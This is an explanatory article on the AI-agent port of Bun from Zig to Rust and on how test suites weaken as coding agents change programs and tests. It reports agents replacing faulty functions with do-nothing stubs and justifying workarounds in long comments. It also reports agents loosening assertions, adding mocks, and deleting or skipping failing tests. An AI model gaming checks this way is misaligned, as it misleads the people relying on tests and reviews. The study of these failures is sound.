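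The next task was to make the rewrite compile. Rust's compiler rejects code with mismatched types and many kinds of unsafe memory use, and it reported about 16,000 errors. The agents had instructions to get every part of the program to compile, and they began replacing faulty functions with stubs, which compile but don't do the work. They also added long comments explaining why their workarounds were acceptable. Only a reviewer or a test that needs the missing function will reveal a stub. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long comment to justify it. According to Sumner, the stubs and the long justifications stopped within a few hours.

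Once the new Bun could run a test file, the agents worked through the failures in about 100 test files at a time. CI then ran the suite on six platforms: Linux, macOS and Windows, each on two types of processor. The number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in two days. On 14 May a build passed on all six platforms. The four test runs before it had failed on every platform, though at least two earlier builds had passed everywhere. After the 14 May build passed, Sumner tried some commands by hand and merged the port.

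Sumner puts the cost of the rewrite at about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices and estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year to do it.

According to Sumner, the agents did not skip or delete any tests, which would have been the easiest ways to make the suite pass. But an agent can also edit a test. One existing test gave the TOML parser 25,000 nested tables and expected an error, because the Zig version would run out of stack memory. The Rust version needed less stack memory and read the whole input. The test failed because the program had improved, so somebody had to change either the test or the program. Sumner does not say which one changed, or how many other tests the agents edited.

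### Reviewers with orders to find fault

Throughout the port, at least two Claude reviewers examined each change in separate conversations, a process Sumner calls adversarial review. They saw the change but not the author's reasoning, and had instructions to assume that the code was wrong.

One of the bugs it caught involved a pipe, a channel through which Bun exchanges data with another program. Bun closes a pipe by passing it to an outside library, which finishes closing it a moment later. The translated code passed the pipe to the library, but Rust then automatically freed the pipe's memory when that block of code ended. The library would have gone on to use the freed memory and then free it again, which can crash a program or corrupt its data. The code compiled and looked plausible, and tests can easily miss such a bug because freed memory often keeps its old contents for a while, so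 the program appears to work.

In Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, Claude reviewers accepted most of the wrong programs they saw. They had to infer from a request what each program should do, and nobody had told them to try to prove it wrong. Bun's reviewers had a detailed guide and, when checking a translation, the original file. They could therefore check whether two pieces of code do the same thing, which is easier than checking whether one does what somebody wanted. Sumner doesn't report what share of the mistakes the reviewers caught, so we can't tell from the port how much these differences helped.

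### What got past the suite

By July the team knew of 19 regressions from the port and had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently.

The clearest example is an assertion, a line inside the program that checks whether something is true. Simplified, it looked like this in the two languages:

```text
assert(graph.insertStale(file) == expected);           // Zig
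debug_assert!(graph.insert_stale(file) == expected);   // Rust
```

In Zig, `assert` is an ordinary function, so the program always evaluates the expression in brackets before calling it. In Rust, `debug_assert!` takes effect only in debug builds, which programmers use during development. The compiler leaves the whole line out of release builds, which users get. In Bun's code, the expression in brackets also added a file to the records used for hot reloading, which updates a web page as the programmer edits its code. Release builds therefore didn't add the file, and hot reloading broke for some projects that use React, a popular library for building web pages.

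To catch this, a test would have had to edit a file in such a project and check that the page updated, using a release build because the debug build worked. A static check, which examines code without running it, would have taken less work. Clippy, Rust's standard tool for this, has an optional rule against putting calls that can change data inside `debug_assert!`.

Another regression came from a number that an agent had meant to replace. Bun keeps the long filenames it meets in a list, and when the main list is full it puts further names in overflow blocks. In Zig each block held 2,048 names. The agent that translated this code wrote 64 instead, with a comment calling the number a stand-in until a later phase of the port. Nobody replaced it. Sumner's figures fit a main list of 8,192 names and 4,095 usable blocks, so the capacity changed as follows:

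$$8{,}192 + 4{,}095 \times 2{,}048 \approx 8.4 \text{ million} \quad\longrightarrow\quad 8{,}192 + 4{,}095 \times 64 = 270{,}272$$

Some real projects exceeded the new limit, and Bun crashed. They also triggered an off-by-one indexing error at the end of the list. The agents had copied the error from the Zig code, where a project would have needed millions of filenames to trigger it.

A test with a few hundred files gives the same result whether a block holds 64 names or 2,048. To catch the error, a test would have had to load more than 270,272 long filenames or compare the capacity of the two versions directly. A text search of the code would also have found it, because the agent had noted in a comment that the number was provisional. The comment refers to a later phase as still to come, so the agent presumably wrote it before Sumner told the reviewers to reject long excuses.

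Two of the other regressions were smaller. The Rust version crashed when it decoded certain UTF-16 text with an odd number of bytes. UTF-16 uses bytes in pairs, and the Zig version had ignored the leftover byte. Running both versions on random bytes would have exposed the difference almost immediately. In the other regression, `bun update` displayed the package `oxfmt` as `oxfmtr` because the Rust version processed colour markers after inserting the package's name instead of before. Detecting this would have required a test that compared the exact characters on an interactive screen.

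These tests wouldn't be especially hard to write, but the team had little reason to write them while Bun was in Zig, where the assertion always ran and the blocks were the right size. People mostly add tests for mistakes that have already been made, and moving a program to another language produces different mistakes.

### Kelley's objection

Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, replied the day after Sumner's post. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026) asks how a suite that missed so many bugs in the Zig code can be enough to catch the bugs in a million lines of unreviewed Rust. Kelley is not neutral either, since relations between the two projects had broken down and the foundation behind Zig had lost Bun's donations of $60,000 a year. But Sumner's own figures support the objection. By July, the coming release had fixed 128 bugs that occur in version 1.3.14, the last version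 written in Zig, and the suite had missed all of them.

To merge the port, Sumner only had to show that the Rust version was no worse than the Zig version, not that Bun was free of bugs. A memory leak that exists in both versions is a bug in Bun, but the translation didn't cause it.

The old Zig version served as a second oracle. Where no test covered a case, somebody could run it or read its code to find out what should happen. Sumner describes people and agents reading the two versions side by side, but he doesn't describe systematically running both on a large set of shared inputs. Such a run would probably have found the UTF-16 crash before any user did.

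It also helped that the port was mechanical. The agents worked file by file and kept the old structure, so they had few chances to misunderstand requirements or make poor design choices. But copying so closely led to the most common kind of regression, in which a line of Rust looks like the Zig original but behaves differently.

Kelley's word "unreviewed" is too strong if agents count as reviewers. Sumner also reports reading a lot of the code next to the Zig original and checking that the reviewing agents were catching real differences. But a person reading 1,000 lines an hour, twelve hours a day, would get through 132,000 lines in 11 days, about 13% of the diff, so people could have read only a small part of the new code before the merge.

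Sumner and Kelley also disagree about whether the team had fuzzed the old version, which means running it on huge numbers of random or altered inputs to see whether it crashes. Sumner writes that the team fuzzed Bun's functions around the clock before the port, while Kelley says the team told Zig's developers it was not fuzzing anything. They may be talking about different times.

The 19 regressions prove Kelley's main point, that passing the suite was not enough. But 19 is a small number for a million-line change, even allowing for faults that nobody had found by July. The compiler, the old code and the reviewing agents also caught mistakes that could have reached users, and no figures show how much each check contributed.

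The Bun team checked a later port with more than a test suite. In October it released `bun check`, a port of TypeScript's type checker that passes all 51,210 of TypeScript's conformance checks. Yet Sumner (2026), in *Bun v1.4.3*, writes that for something so complex these tests "aren't enough". The team therefore took 72 open-source projects, deliberately misconfigured them, for example by leaving out packages they need, and ran both the original and the port on them. Every error had to match in file, line, column and error code. This is a far more thorough use of the old program as an oracle than any Sumner describes for the May port.

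### After the merge

The team kept looking for faults after merging the port, which was not yet in a stable release. Two days after the merge, according to the daily changelog *Security hardening and resolver cleanup* (2026), Sumner fixed 36 security problems in Bun's runtime, package manager, parsers and network code. The changelog doesn't separate new problems from those that came from the Zig version, but the test suite had presumably passed with all 36 present. By July the team had completed 11 rounds of security review with an Anthropic tool and fuzzed Bun's parsers 100 billion times. The fuzzing led to about 15 pull requests with fixes that agents wrote and people reviewed.

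Claude Code, which runs on Bun, switched to the Rust version on 17 June, two months before the stable release. Sumner writes that it started 10% faster on Linux and that otherwise "barely anyone noticed". Willison (2026) confirmed the switch by searching an installed copy of Claude Code, which contained the names of 563 Rust source files. The switch was a very large trial, much like a canary release, but it tested Bun with only one application. Claude Code has little use for hot reloading of React pages, for example, so the trial would not have revealed the missing file.

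Bun 1.4, the first stable release in Rust, came out on 20 August, about six weeks later than Sumner had first announced. The team strengthened the test suite in the meantime. Sumner and colleagues report that CI now runs 1,517 more of Node's tests on every commit than it did for version 1.3.

The next update followed on 4 September. Sumner's release notes for *Bun v1.4.1* (2026) list at least 15 fixes for regressions in 1.4.0. Network requests with a time limit of four seconds or less timed out too early. On macOS, Bun could not find some addresses available only through a company's private network. If an array contained itself, converting it to text caused an error, which broke part of a popular 3D graphics library. Some of these 15 regressions may well be porting mistakes like the earlier 19, but the notes don't give the causes, and version 1.4 also brought months of new features and rebuilt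 components that could have introduced them.

The release also changed some behaviour on purpose, so a project that fails after the upgrade does not prove that the translation was bad. *Bun 1.3→1.4 移行ログ*, a post on the Japanese blog エンジニアノート (2026), describes four things that broke when its author upgraded two projects, including configuration files that the stricter new version no longer accepted. It refers readers to Bun's official list of breaking changes.

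The 1.4.1 update introduced two regressions, which the team fixed a day later. Dylan Conway (2026) explains in *Bun v1.4.2* that `bun build` could give two variables the same name, so programs using the web framework Elysia failed to load. The other fault kept data in memory for too long. Both came from new work on the Rust version, not from the port, and the test suite missed both even though it was larger than in May. The team added a test for the variable names along with the fix.

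Companies still adopted the new version. By the end of October, Trigger.dev, which runs background tasks for other companies' software, had removed Node.js from its new Bun system and was running both its customers' code and its own on Bun 1.4.4, according to *The Bun runtime, now even bunnier* (Allam, 2026).

### Why a port is easier to check than a new feature

An earlier, smaller port used an even stricter check. In February 2026 Willison described how Andreas Kling, who leads the Ladybird browser project, used Claude Code and Codex to port part of the browser's JavaScript engine, LibJS, from C++ to Rust. This part reads JavaScript, builds a tree that represents its structure, and turns the tree into bytecode, simple instructions that the engine can run. Kling chose what to port and in what order, and steered the agents with hundreds of small prompts. They produced about 25,000 lines in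 two weeks.

Ladybird could use test262, the standard conformance suite for JavaScript, and Kling also required the old and new versions to produce byte-for-byte identical output. Any JavaScript file could then serve as a test, with the old version's output as the expected result. Kling reported no regressions. Bun's developers could compare some parts of their program this way, such as its parsers, but much of what Bun does depends on timing, memory and the network, which vary from run to run. Their port was about 40 times as large as Ladybird's and took slightly less time.

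Agents that build something new have no old version to compare their work with. In January 2026, Cursor had hundreds of agents write a web browser from scratch. They produced over a million lines in about a week, as much code as the Bun port added. Willison got the browser running and found its pages legible but visibly wrong in places, with unstyled buttons and a huge plus sign on Google's home page. The agents had the text of several web standards to work from. They also used older models than Sumner's, so the lack of an old version explains only part of the difference.

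To check a Rust port of the online shop's delivery-fee function, a team could run the old and new versions on all thousand order totals and compare the answers, without knowing the shop's rule. If the original had `>` where the owner wanted `>=`, the port would have it too, and the comparison would show no difference. But when the owner introduces discounts, somebody has to decide whether free delivery depends on the price before or after the discount and put the answer into a test, because the old function doesn't cover discounts.

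Most of Bun's work since May has been of this second kind, and agents do most of it. Piirainen counted 15,800 commits in one month from robobun, the account Bun's agents use, and quotes Sumner as saying that most pull requests now "come from Claude prompting Claude". Where Bun imitates Node.js or follows a published standard, the team can still borrow outside tests, as it did with the 1,517 from Node. For features that exist only in Bun, the team has no other program to compare with, so whoever decides what a feature should do has to supply its tests.

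## How test suites grow weaker while still passing

A test suite fits the version of the program it was written for. When the program changes, some tests fail, and someone has to deal with them. Other tests still pass but no longer check what they used to, and some new behaviour may have no tests. CI reports a pass in both of these cases. Test suites weakened this way long before AI, but agents now make many of the changes and edit many of the tests.

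### How a suite loses strength

Suppose the shop lowers its free-delivery threshold from 50 to 40 dollars. An agent edits the function and writes `>` by mistake:

```diff
 def delivery_fee(total):
-    if total >= 50:
+    if total > 40:
         return 0
     return 5
```

The suite's three tests, for totals of 80, 50 and 20 dollars, all still pass. The test at 50 dollars used to check the threshold, but the threshold is now 40, so the test only checks an ordinary order well above it. No test catches the mistake that makes a customer who spends exactly 40 dollars pay for delivery. Programmers call the 50-dollar test a stale test, one that still passes after a change but no longer checks the intended behaviour. When the threshold was 50, the three tests killed all five mutants in the earlier table. If the agent had written the new function correctly, with `>= 40`, the same tests would kill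 only three of the same five kinds of mutant, and the mutation score would fall from 100% to 60% without anyone editing a test.

If the shop also adds express delivery and nobody writes a test for it, the old tests are as good as before but cover a smaller share of the program. This gap is easier to find than a stale test because coverage falls.

The remaining losses come from edits to the tests. An agent that can't get a test to pass can loosen its assertion:

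```python
# Before
assert delivery_fee(50) == 0

# After
assert delivery_fee(50) in (0, 5)
```

The second version passes whether or not the customer gets free delivery. New tests can also be this loose. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, includes a test that GPT-5.4 wrote for a function that processes incoming mail in paperless-ngx, a document management program. GPT-5.4 chose a case in which the program had already seen every message, and checked that the function returned 0 and left the messages alone. As part of the benchmark, the whole body of the function was then replaced with `return 0`, and the test still passed. In *Beyond Test Presence* (2026), 14.63% of the assertions that agents wrote were weak, a somewhat larger share than in tests by people.

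Many projects keep expected outputs in separate files, called golden files or snapshots, and one command can replace them all with the program's current output. This saves hours after an intended format change, but it also turns any fault in the current output into the expected result. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 472 pull requests in which agents made a program faster and changed its tests. Of the test files that Codex touched, 85% already existed, and most of those were regenerated golden files in a single project, mochilang/mochi. Making a program faster should normally not change its output, so these edits need an explanation. They may be justified, for instance if the files contain code that a compiler produces.

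A test can also stop exercising the real program. A mock is a stand-in that returns a fixed answer in place of a component:

```python
# Before
def test_bill_for_small_order():
    assert amount_due(20, 0) == 25

# After
def test_bill_for_small_order():
    with patch("shop.delivery_fee", return_value=5):
        assert amount_due(20, 0) == 25
```

The first version runs the real fee function and fails if the fee is wrong. The second replaces that function with a mock that always returns 5. Mocks make sense for a payment service that charges real money, but a test can't find faults in a component it has replaced.

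The evidence on whether agents overuse mocks is mixed. According to *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026), 36% of agents' test changes added mocks, compared with 28% of non-agent test changes in the same projects. Milanese and colleagues compared tests of equal length within Java projects and detected no difference in mock use, though their estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate one. Some teams already restrict mocks. For example, the open-source project browser-use instructs agents to "Never mock anything in tests, always use real objects!!", with an exception only for the language model.

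Finally, an agent can mark a failing test as skipped, or delete it. CI then reports a pass, and the only trace is a slightly different number of tests. Milanese and colleagues cite earlier reports, including Anthropic's 2025 description of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, of agents that deleted failing tests or edited their expected values instead of fixing the code. Removing tests seems to be uncommon in work that projects accept. In *Merged, Not Measured*, only 3 of the 472 pull requests did so.

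### Telling an update from a weakening

In an earlier example, a programmer broke the delivery threshold and hid the regression by changing the expected fee for a 50-dollar order from 0 to 5. If the owner had raised the threshold to 60 dollars, the same edit would have been correct. The test fails after the code change in both cases, so a reviewer needs a reason from outside the code to tell them apart, such as the owner's request, a customer's complaint or a published standard.

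Running an edited test on both the old and new versions of the program can help a team find loosened assertions. If the test passes on both, it doesn't check the change. The assertion `in (0, 5)` passes on both. An assertion that now expects 5 fails on the old version, which shows that the test is still strict but not that 5 is the right fee.

Loosening a test is sometimes right. A test that requires the exact wording of an error message will fail when somebody corrects a spelling mistake in the message. Bun's test with 25,000 nested tables also failed because the program had improved. But a looser test should still reject wrong results, and the team can check this by running it on the mutants that the stricter version killed.

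Deleting a test is legitimate when the feature it covered has been removed, so the reviewer can check whether the code it exercised still exists. Milanese and colleagues suggest two more quick checks. The reviewer can see whether an edited test still contains an assertion and, when a pull request only adds tests, which part of the code they run. Some teams also prevent agents from editing certain tests. The checks all start from an edit to the tests, so they can't find a stale test, which nobody has edited.

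### How well agents find the tests that need changing

*Breaking, Stale, or Missing?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces TEBench, a benchmark that measures whether agents can find stale tests when asked to. The researchers started with 67,670 commits (saved changes) from 14 well-known open-source Java projects and kept those in which developers had changed both the program and its tests in a way that affected test results or coverage. Further filtering left 314 tasks from 10 projects.

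For each task, the researchers applied the developers' change to the program but left the tests unchanged. They told the agent that the program was up to date and that the tests might not be. The agent could edit tests and build settings but not the program. The researchers then compared the tests the agent changed or added with those the developers had changed or added.

The developers' edits fall into three types. A breaking test fails after the change. A stale test still passes, but the developers updated it to match the new behaviour. A missing test is one the developers had to add. Most tasks involve more than one type.

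The researchers tried seven configurations: Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Codex with GPT-5.3 Codex, and OpenCode, an open-source agent, with Sonnet 4.6 and four Chinese models. They scored each one by F1, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of the agent's edits that were in the right place, and recall is the share of the necessary edits that the agent made:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

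Suppose 10 tests need attention and an agent edits 15, including 6 of those 10. Its precision is 6/15, or 40%, its recall is 6/10, or 60%, and its F1 is 48%. F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high, so an agent can't get a high score by editing every test or by editing only the most obvious one.

The actual results were similar to the example. Overall F1 ranged from 45.7% to 49.4%. Changing the model inside OpenCode changed the score by at most 3.6 points, and running Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code instead of OpenCode changed it by 1.2 points. The type of test made a much larger difference. The table gives averages over the seven configurations.

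| Type of test | Tasks that include it | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking | 172 | 53% | 68% | 60% |
| Missing | 199 | 64% | 45% | 53% |
| Stale | 207 | 31% | 42% | 36% |

The agents overlooked more than half of the stale tests, even though their instructions warned them that the tests might be out of date and that passing was not enough. Agents doing ordinary work usually get no such warning.

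One of the tasks comes from jsoup, a library that reads HTML and can print it with line breaks and indentation. Its developers changed 12 lines so that the first inline element in a block, such as a link, starts on its own indented line even if blank space comes before it. Three existing tests failed because they checked for the old layout. A fourth, `unwrap()`, kept passing because it removed all line breaks from the output before comparing it with the expected text. The developers rewrote `unwrap()` to compare the formatted output and added a test that checks the indentation for three kinds of input.

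Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode with Sonnet 4.6 all repaired the three failing tests, and none of them touched `unwrap()`. Codex also added a test, which covered one of the developers' three kinds of input. According to its log, Codex read the change, searched for related tests and ran one test file, in which one test failed. It corrected that test and wrote the new one, whose expected value was wrong at first. Then it ran the whole suite, found two more failures in another part of the project and corrected those. It stopped once every test passed and coverage was adequate.

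An agent working this way makes repairs only after a failure. A stale test passes just as a healthy one does, so rerunning the suite doesn't show which tests are stale. Coverage doesn't either, because `unwrap()` runs the changed code but ignores the part of the output that changed. To find the problem, an agent has to read a passing test, notice that it discards line breaks, and connect this with a change to line breaks.

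A simple mechanical check is not a good substitute for an agent either. Shang and colleagues wrote a program that flagged every test that directly used a changed class or method. It found 59% of the stale tests, more than any agent did, but 98% of the tests it flagged, more than 39,000, needed no change. It also missed a third of all the affected tests because they depended on the changed code only indirectly.

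The agents had more trouble finding stale tests than updating them. Their edits scored 78 out of 100 on tasks with only stale tests, close to the 84 they scored on tasks with only breaking tests. The score combines whether the tests run, whether they cover the same code as the developers' tests, and how similar the wording is. A prompt that lists the existing tests of each changed method and asks the agent to reconsider them one by one might therefore help considerably, though the benchmark didn't include such a prompt.

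The scores probably understate how useful the agents' edits were, because the researchers counted any edit the developers hadn't made as an error, even if it improved the suite. When only one test needed changing, the agents edited about 3.6 on average, and some of the extra edits may have been worthwhile. The category of stale tests is also broad, since a developer may extend a passing test that was still sound. The researchers selected commits in which people had updated the tests, so the 207 tasks with stale tests don't show how often a typical change makes a test stale. The models date from early 2026, and newer ones may read passing tests more carefully.

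### What agents do to tests in real projects

Milanese and colleagues compared 114,134 merged pull requests in 391 Java projects to measure how often agents revise existing tests. They looked separately at tests of the code that the pull request changed, tests that accompanied unrelated changes, and pull requests that changed only tests. They report odds ratios, where 1 means no difference between pull requests with and without an agent.

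In a typical project, compared with pull requests made without agents, about 7 to 10 more of every 100 made with agents added a test, 5 to 8 fewer modified an existing test and 1 to 4 fewer deleted one. The odds ratios were 1.50 to 1.58 for adding a test, 0.70 to 0.76 for modifying one and 0.51 to 0.77 for deleting one.

Agents' pull requests contained fewer test deletions than people's, which suggests that agents don't routinely delete tests that get in their way. The gap was smallest for tests of the code that the pull request changed. This fits a pattern in which agents delete tests when a feature is removed and otherwise keep them. When they edited a test, agents were about as likely as people to remove or rewrite an assertion (14.0% of edited tests against 13.9%) and more likely to add one (23.5% against 19.6%).

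The same figures fit the accumulation of stale tests fairly well, since an agent that adds new tests and leaves the old ones alone will leave stale ones behind. Stale tests don't necessarily weaken the suite. If the agent that lowered the threshold to 40 dollars adds a good test at exactly 40, the old test at 50 does no harm. The suite weakens only if the new tests are worse than the old ones were before they went stale, and this study didn't measure that. The pattern may also arise simply because developers give agents the kind of work that needs new tests.

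These are averages, and some projects look worse. The researchers found that 458 of the tests that agents edited (0.79%) and 1,658 of those that people edited (0.49%) lost every assertion in their own code. These cases were concentrated in a few projects, and in seven of them agents made such edits clearly more often than people. Some of the edits may only have moved the checks into a shared helper function. The study includes only merged pull requests, so reviewers may already have rejected the worst attempts to weaken a test. The figures could be worse where nobody reads the changes to tests.

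Milanese and colleagues were able to build and run 95 of the projects. They detected no difference in coverage between pull requests with and without agent involvement when both the program and its tests changed. The suite executed 51.3% of the new program lines if an agent was involved and 48.1% if not, and the data are compatible with coverage anywhere from about 3 points lower to about 9 points higher for agents. In pull requests that only added or changed tests, agents' tests executed 44.5% of the code in the classes they reached, compared with 55.6% for people's tests, but only 11 projects had such pull requests from both groups.

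*Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,387 pull requests in which agents changed program code and found that 50.4% changed no tests. Existing tests executed 61.5% of the changed lines in Java and 27.0% in Python. In 64.8% of the merged Python pull requests that the researchers could run, existing tests executed none of the changed lines. When CI passes such a change, it shows at most that the rest of the program still works.

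The agents' tests closed part of this gap, raising average coverage of the changed lines from 70.5% to 86.1% in Java and from 24.8% to 34.5% in Python. But only 36% of the Java pull requests with tests and 22% of the Python ones improved coverage at all. Three quarters of the Python pull requests that didn't improve it had added new tests, but those tests ran other code. Error-handling code was tested least. About 81% of the lines that agents added to Python's error-handling blocks never ran in any test. Those lines run only when something goes wrong, so they may run for the first time when a user hits an error.

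Dipongkor and colleagues found a group of Java pull requests in which agents deleted 82 tests and added 31. The group includes only pull requests whose tests hadn't improved coverage. There are fewer than 41 of them, so a few large clean-ups could account for most of the deletions. This is weak evidence compared with the larger study, which covered 391 projects.

People's pull requests might have similarly low coverage. Dipongkor and colleagues had none for comparison, and Milanese and colleagues found that people leave about half of their new lines untested too. Agents have also been adding tests more often: *Do Autonomous Agents Contribute Test Code?* (Haque, Ingale and Csallner, 2026) found that the share of agents' pull requests that touched test files rose from 31% in January 2025 to 52% in July. But even if agents test no worse than people, they write code faster, so a project can accumulate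 as much untested code in months as it once did in years.

### How a small monthly loss adds up

A simple model shows how this could weaken a suite. All its numbers are invented. Suppose a project starts with a mutation score of 0.80. Each month, agents replace 10% of the code, chosen at random, and write tests for it that kill half of its mutants. The old tests stay as good as they were for the code that remains. If M is the score and t is the number of months,

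$$M_{t+1} = 0.9\,M_t + 0.1 \times 0.50, \qquad\text{so}\qquad M_t = 0.50 + 0.30 \times 0.9^{\,t}$$

The last column of the table applies the earlier calculation for a passing suite, under the assumptions that 20% of changes are wrong, as before, and that the suite catches real mistakes as often as it kills mutants.

| Month | Mutation score | Chance that a passing change is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 4.8% |
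| 3 | 0.72 | 6.6% |
| 6 | 0.66 | 7.8% |
| 12 | 0.58 | 9.4% |
| 24 | 0.52 | 10.6% |

After a year the score is about 0.58, and a passing change is twice as likely to be wrong as at the start, even though every run of the suite may have passed. The score never falls by more than 0.03 in a month, so no single drop looks alarming.

In this model the score always moves toward 0.50, the score of the new tests. How fast agents replace code affects only how soon it gets there. If they replaced 20% a month, the score would be 0.52 after a year. If the new tests scored 0.80, there would be no loss, and if they scored 0.90, the suite would slowly improve. A team that wants to keep its suite strong should therefore worry more about the quality of the tests added with new code than about the amount of new code.

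The 0.50 figure may be too low. The best agents in Egashira and colleagues' benchmark killed about half of the mutants, but those mutants may be harder to kill than the mechanical ones in an ordinary mutation score. On the other hand, the model leaves out damage to the old tests. If the old tests also lost 1% of their kills each month to loosened assertions and new mocks, the score after a year would be 0.54.

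No published study seems to have tracked over many months how many faults the tests catch in a single real repository maintained by agents, so the gradual loss is inferred from snapshots. Milanese and colleagues write that only an analysis of each project's history can show whether obsolete tests are accumulating. *Testing with AI Agents* (2026) found that agents' tests contain more assertions than people's and raise coverage about as much, but it leaves the question of whether they also catch more faults to future work.

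The closest studies measure the quality of the code, not the strength of its tests. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) follows 26,283 merged pull requests for 90 days and reports on code quality and maintenance. In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) had agents extend their own programs through three to eight rounds of new requirements. In 77% of the runs, a growing share of the program's complexity ended up in functions that were already complicated. Such functions have more paths to test, so a suite presumably has to grow faster to stay equally strong. But the researchers graded the programs with their own hidden tests and didn't measure how good the agents' tests were.

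### How to measure the loss

The easiest check is for CI to record how many tests ran, how many it skipped and how many assertions the tests made, and to compare these numbers with last week's. This would have revealed the 44 tests that disappeared at Anthropic. A drop is only a reason to investigate, because removing a feature also removes its tests. Counting can't detect a stale test, a mock or a loosened assertion, because the number of assertions stays the same.

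A team can detect all of these by running the same mutation tool with the same settings every month and comparing the scores. The overall score reflects changes to both the program and the tests, so it helps to report separately on code that hasn't changed. If the score falls there, somebody has weakened, skipped or deleted tests. If it falls only in new code, the new tests are weaker than the old ones.

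Fotinós and Cabral describe a stricter method, which keeps the program fixed and runs successive versions of the suite on the same mutants, so any difference in results comes from the tests alone. They assume that each version contains all the tests of the one before, so their mathematics can measure what new tests add but doesn't directly cover deletions or edits.

A simple count of surviving mutants can fall, making the tests look better, even though no test has caught anything. *Latent Mutants* (2025), which traces surviving mutants through project histories, points out that a mutant disappears when somebody deletes the line it altered.

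Repeated mutation runs can also help reverse the loss. At Google, a tool showed developers surviving mutants during code review. *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (2021) found that the developers wrote more and stronger tests in response, and that the more mutants a file had been through, the less likely a new one was to survive. The study looked at human developers, so it doesn't show that agents would respond the same way.

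All this assumes that a suite with a higher mutation score catches more real bugs. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*, tested that assumption on AI-written tests. They had 11 models write tests for the faulty and corrected versions of 318 Java methods with real bugs. Some models ran both with and without extended reasoning, for a total of 13 settings, and the models wrote more than 100,000 tests in all. A suite detected a bug if at least one of its tests passed on the corrected method and failed on the faulty one.

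When the models worked from the corrected code, the settings whose tests had higher mutation scores and branch coverage also found more bugs. The correlation was 0.86 for both measures, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 none. Among suites by the same model, both correlations were weak. When the models worked from the faulty code, coverage had almost no relation to whether the tests would expose the bug. The researchers didn't compute mutation scores in that case, because mutation testing needs a suite that passes, and a test that exposes the bug fails.

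So the two measures are fairly good for choosing between models that write regression tests for code that already works. Tracking one suite from month to month is probably more like comparing suites by the same model, because the differences are small. If so, a fall of 2 points in the mutation score means little. A fall from 0.80 to 0.58 would be much harder to dismiss. But Zhao and colleagues didn't study suites over time, so their results don't show how large a fall has to be before it matters. The study also used models from 2025.

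A more direct measure is to replay bugs from the project's history. The team undoes an old bug fix in a copy of the current program and runs the current tests, at least one of which should fail. Some old bugs never got a test, so the first run serves as a baseline. If the suite caught 45 of 50 bugs in January and catches 38 of the same 50 in June, it now misses at least seven bugs it used to catch, and the team can look up which tests caught them.

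Replaying old bugs gets harder as agents rewrite the program. Once agents have replaced the code around an old fix, the team can't simply undo the fix and has to either recreate the bug in the new code or drop it from the list. If 10% of the code changes each month, as in the model, only about 28% of the original code remains after a year. The list then mostly covers the parts of the program that have changed least, so the team has to keep adding recent bugs and use mutants for features that haven't had bugs yet.

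## What changes when reviewers stop reading the diffs

A person who reads the diff before a merge can catch most of these losses, but not stale tests, because the diff doesn't show them. Agents now submit more changes than many teams can read, and some programmers think people should stop trying to read them all. If people stop reading the diffs, they may not know when an agent changes what the tests require.

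### What a reviewer adds to a passing suite

Suppose the shop's owner has settled the question about discounts. Free delivery depends on the price of the goods after the discount, and both the code and its test follow that rule. Later, someone asks an agent to simplify the checkout code, and the agent submits this pull request:

```diff
 def amount_due(basket, discount):
-    goods = basket - discount
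-    return goods + delivery_fee(goods)
+    return basket + delivery_fee(basket) - discount

 def test_discount_can_end_free_delivery():
-    assert amount_due(55, 10) == 50
+    assert amount_due(55, 10) == 45
```

The new code is shorter, but it calculates the delivery fee from the price before the discount. The test failed, so the agent changed the expected value from 50 to 45. CI now passes, and the shop has a delivery policy that its owner never chose.

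A reviewer can spot the problem without knowing the shop's rule. Simplifying code shouldn't change anyone's bill, so the edited amount needs an explanation. The test's name is also wrong now, because this discount no longer ends free delivery.

Reviewers can also ask about things that no test covers. In both versions, a 70-dollar discount on 55 dollars of goods gives a negative bill, and a careful reader might ask whether the shop intends this. Other comments draw on knowledge of the rest of the program. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) found that 6.5% of comments on agents' pull requests name existing code outside the change. In one, the reviewer wrote only "Use rootedParentOf util function", pointing to a function the project already had, which an agent could duplicate and still pass every test.

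Sometimes the whole change is a mistake. Andrew Lamb, who helps maintain the open-source database query engine Apache DataFusion, describes seeing a lot of AI-generated code that is "correct" but solves the wrong problem, or a problem nobody has (Lamb, 2026, *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*).

Code review also misses problems. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), Newman, Bird and colleagues interviewed a developer whose team merged an AI-written fix to a mail product. The fix solved the reported problem but broke the way people nearly always view mail, and the team noticed only after the merge.

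### What developers say about their reviews

In November 2026 LeadDev, a publisher and conference organiser for engineering managers, released a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey and benefits if companies see human review as a bottleneck. *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders* (Kerner, 2026) reports that 47% said their organisations rely on coding agents to review the code those agents wrote, and 45% called review capacity the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Only 26% were very confident that they understand AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones, and 14% said their organisations have clear standards for reviewing AI-generated code and apply them consistently.

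In the same survey, 82% of respondents said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. However, 58% said they understand the intent of a change but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly check that the code runs and passes its tests. For that 11%, review adds very little to what CI already checks. Only 22% said their organisations track defects that reach production, so most have no direct way to tell whether lighter review is letting more bugs through.

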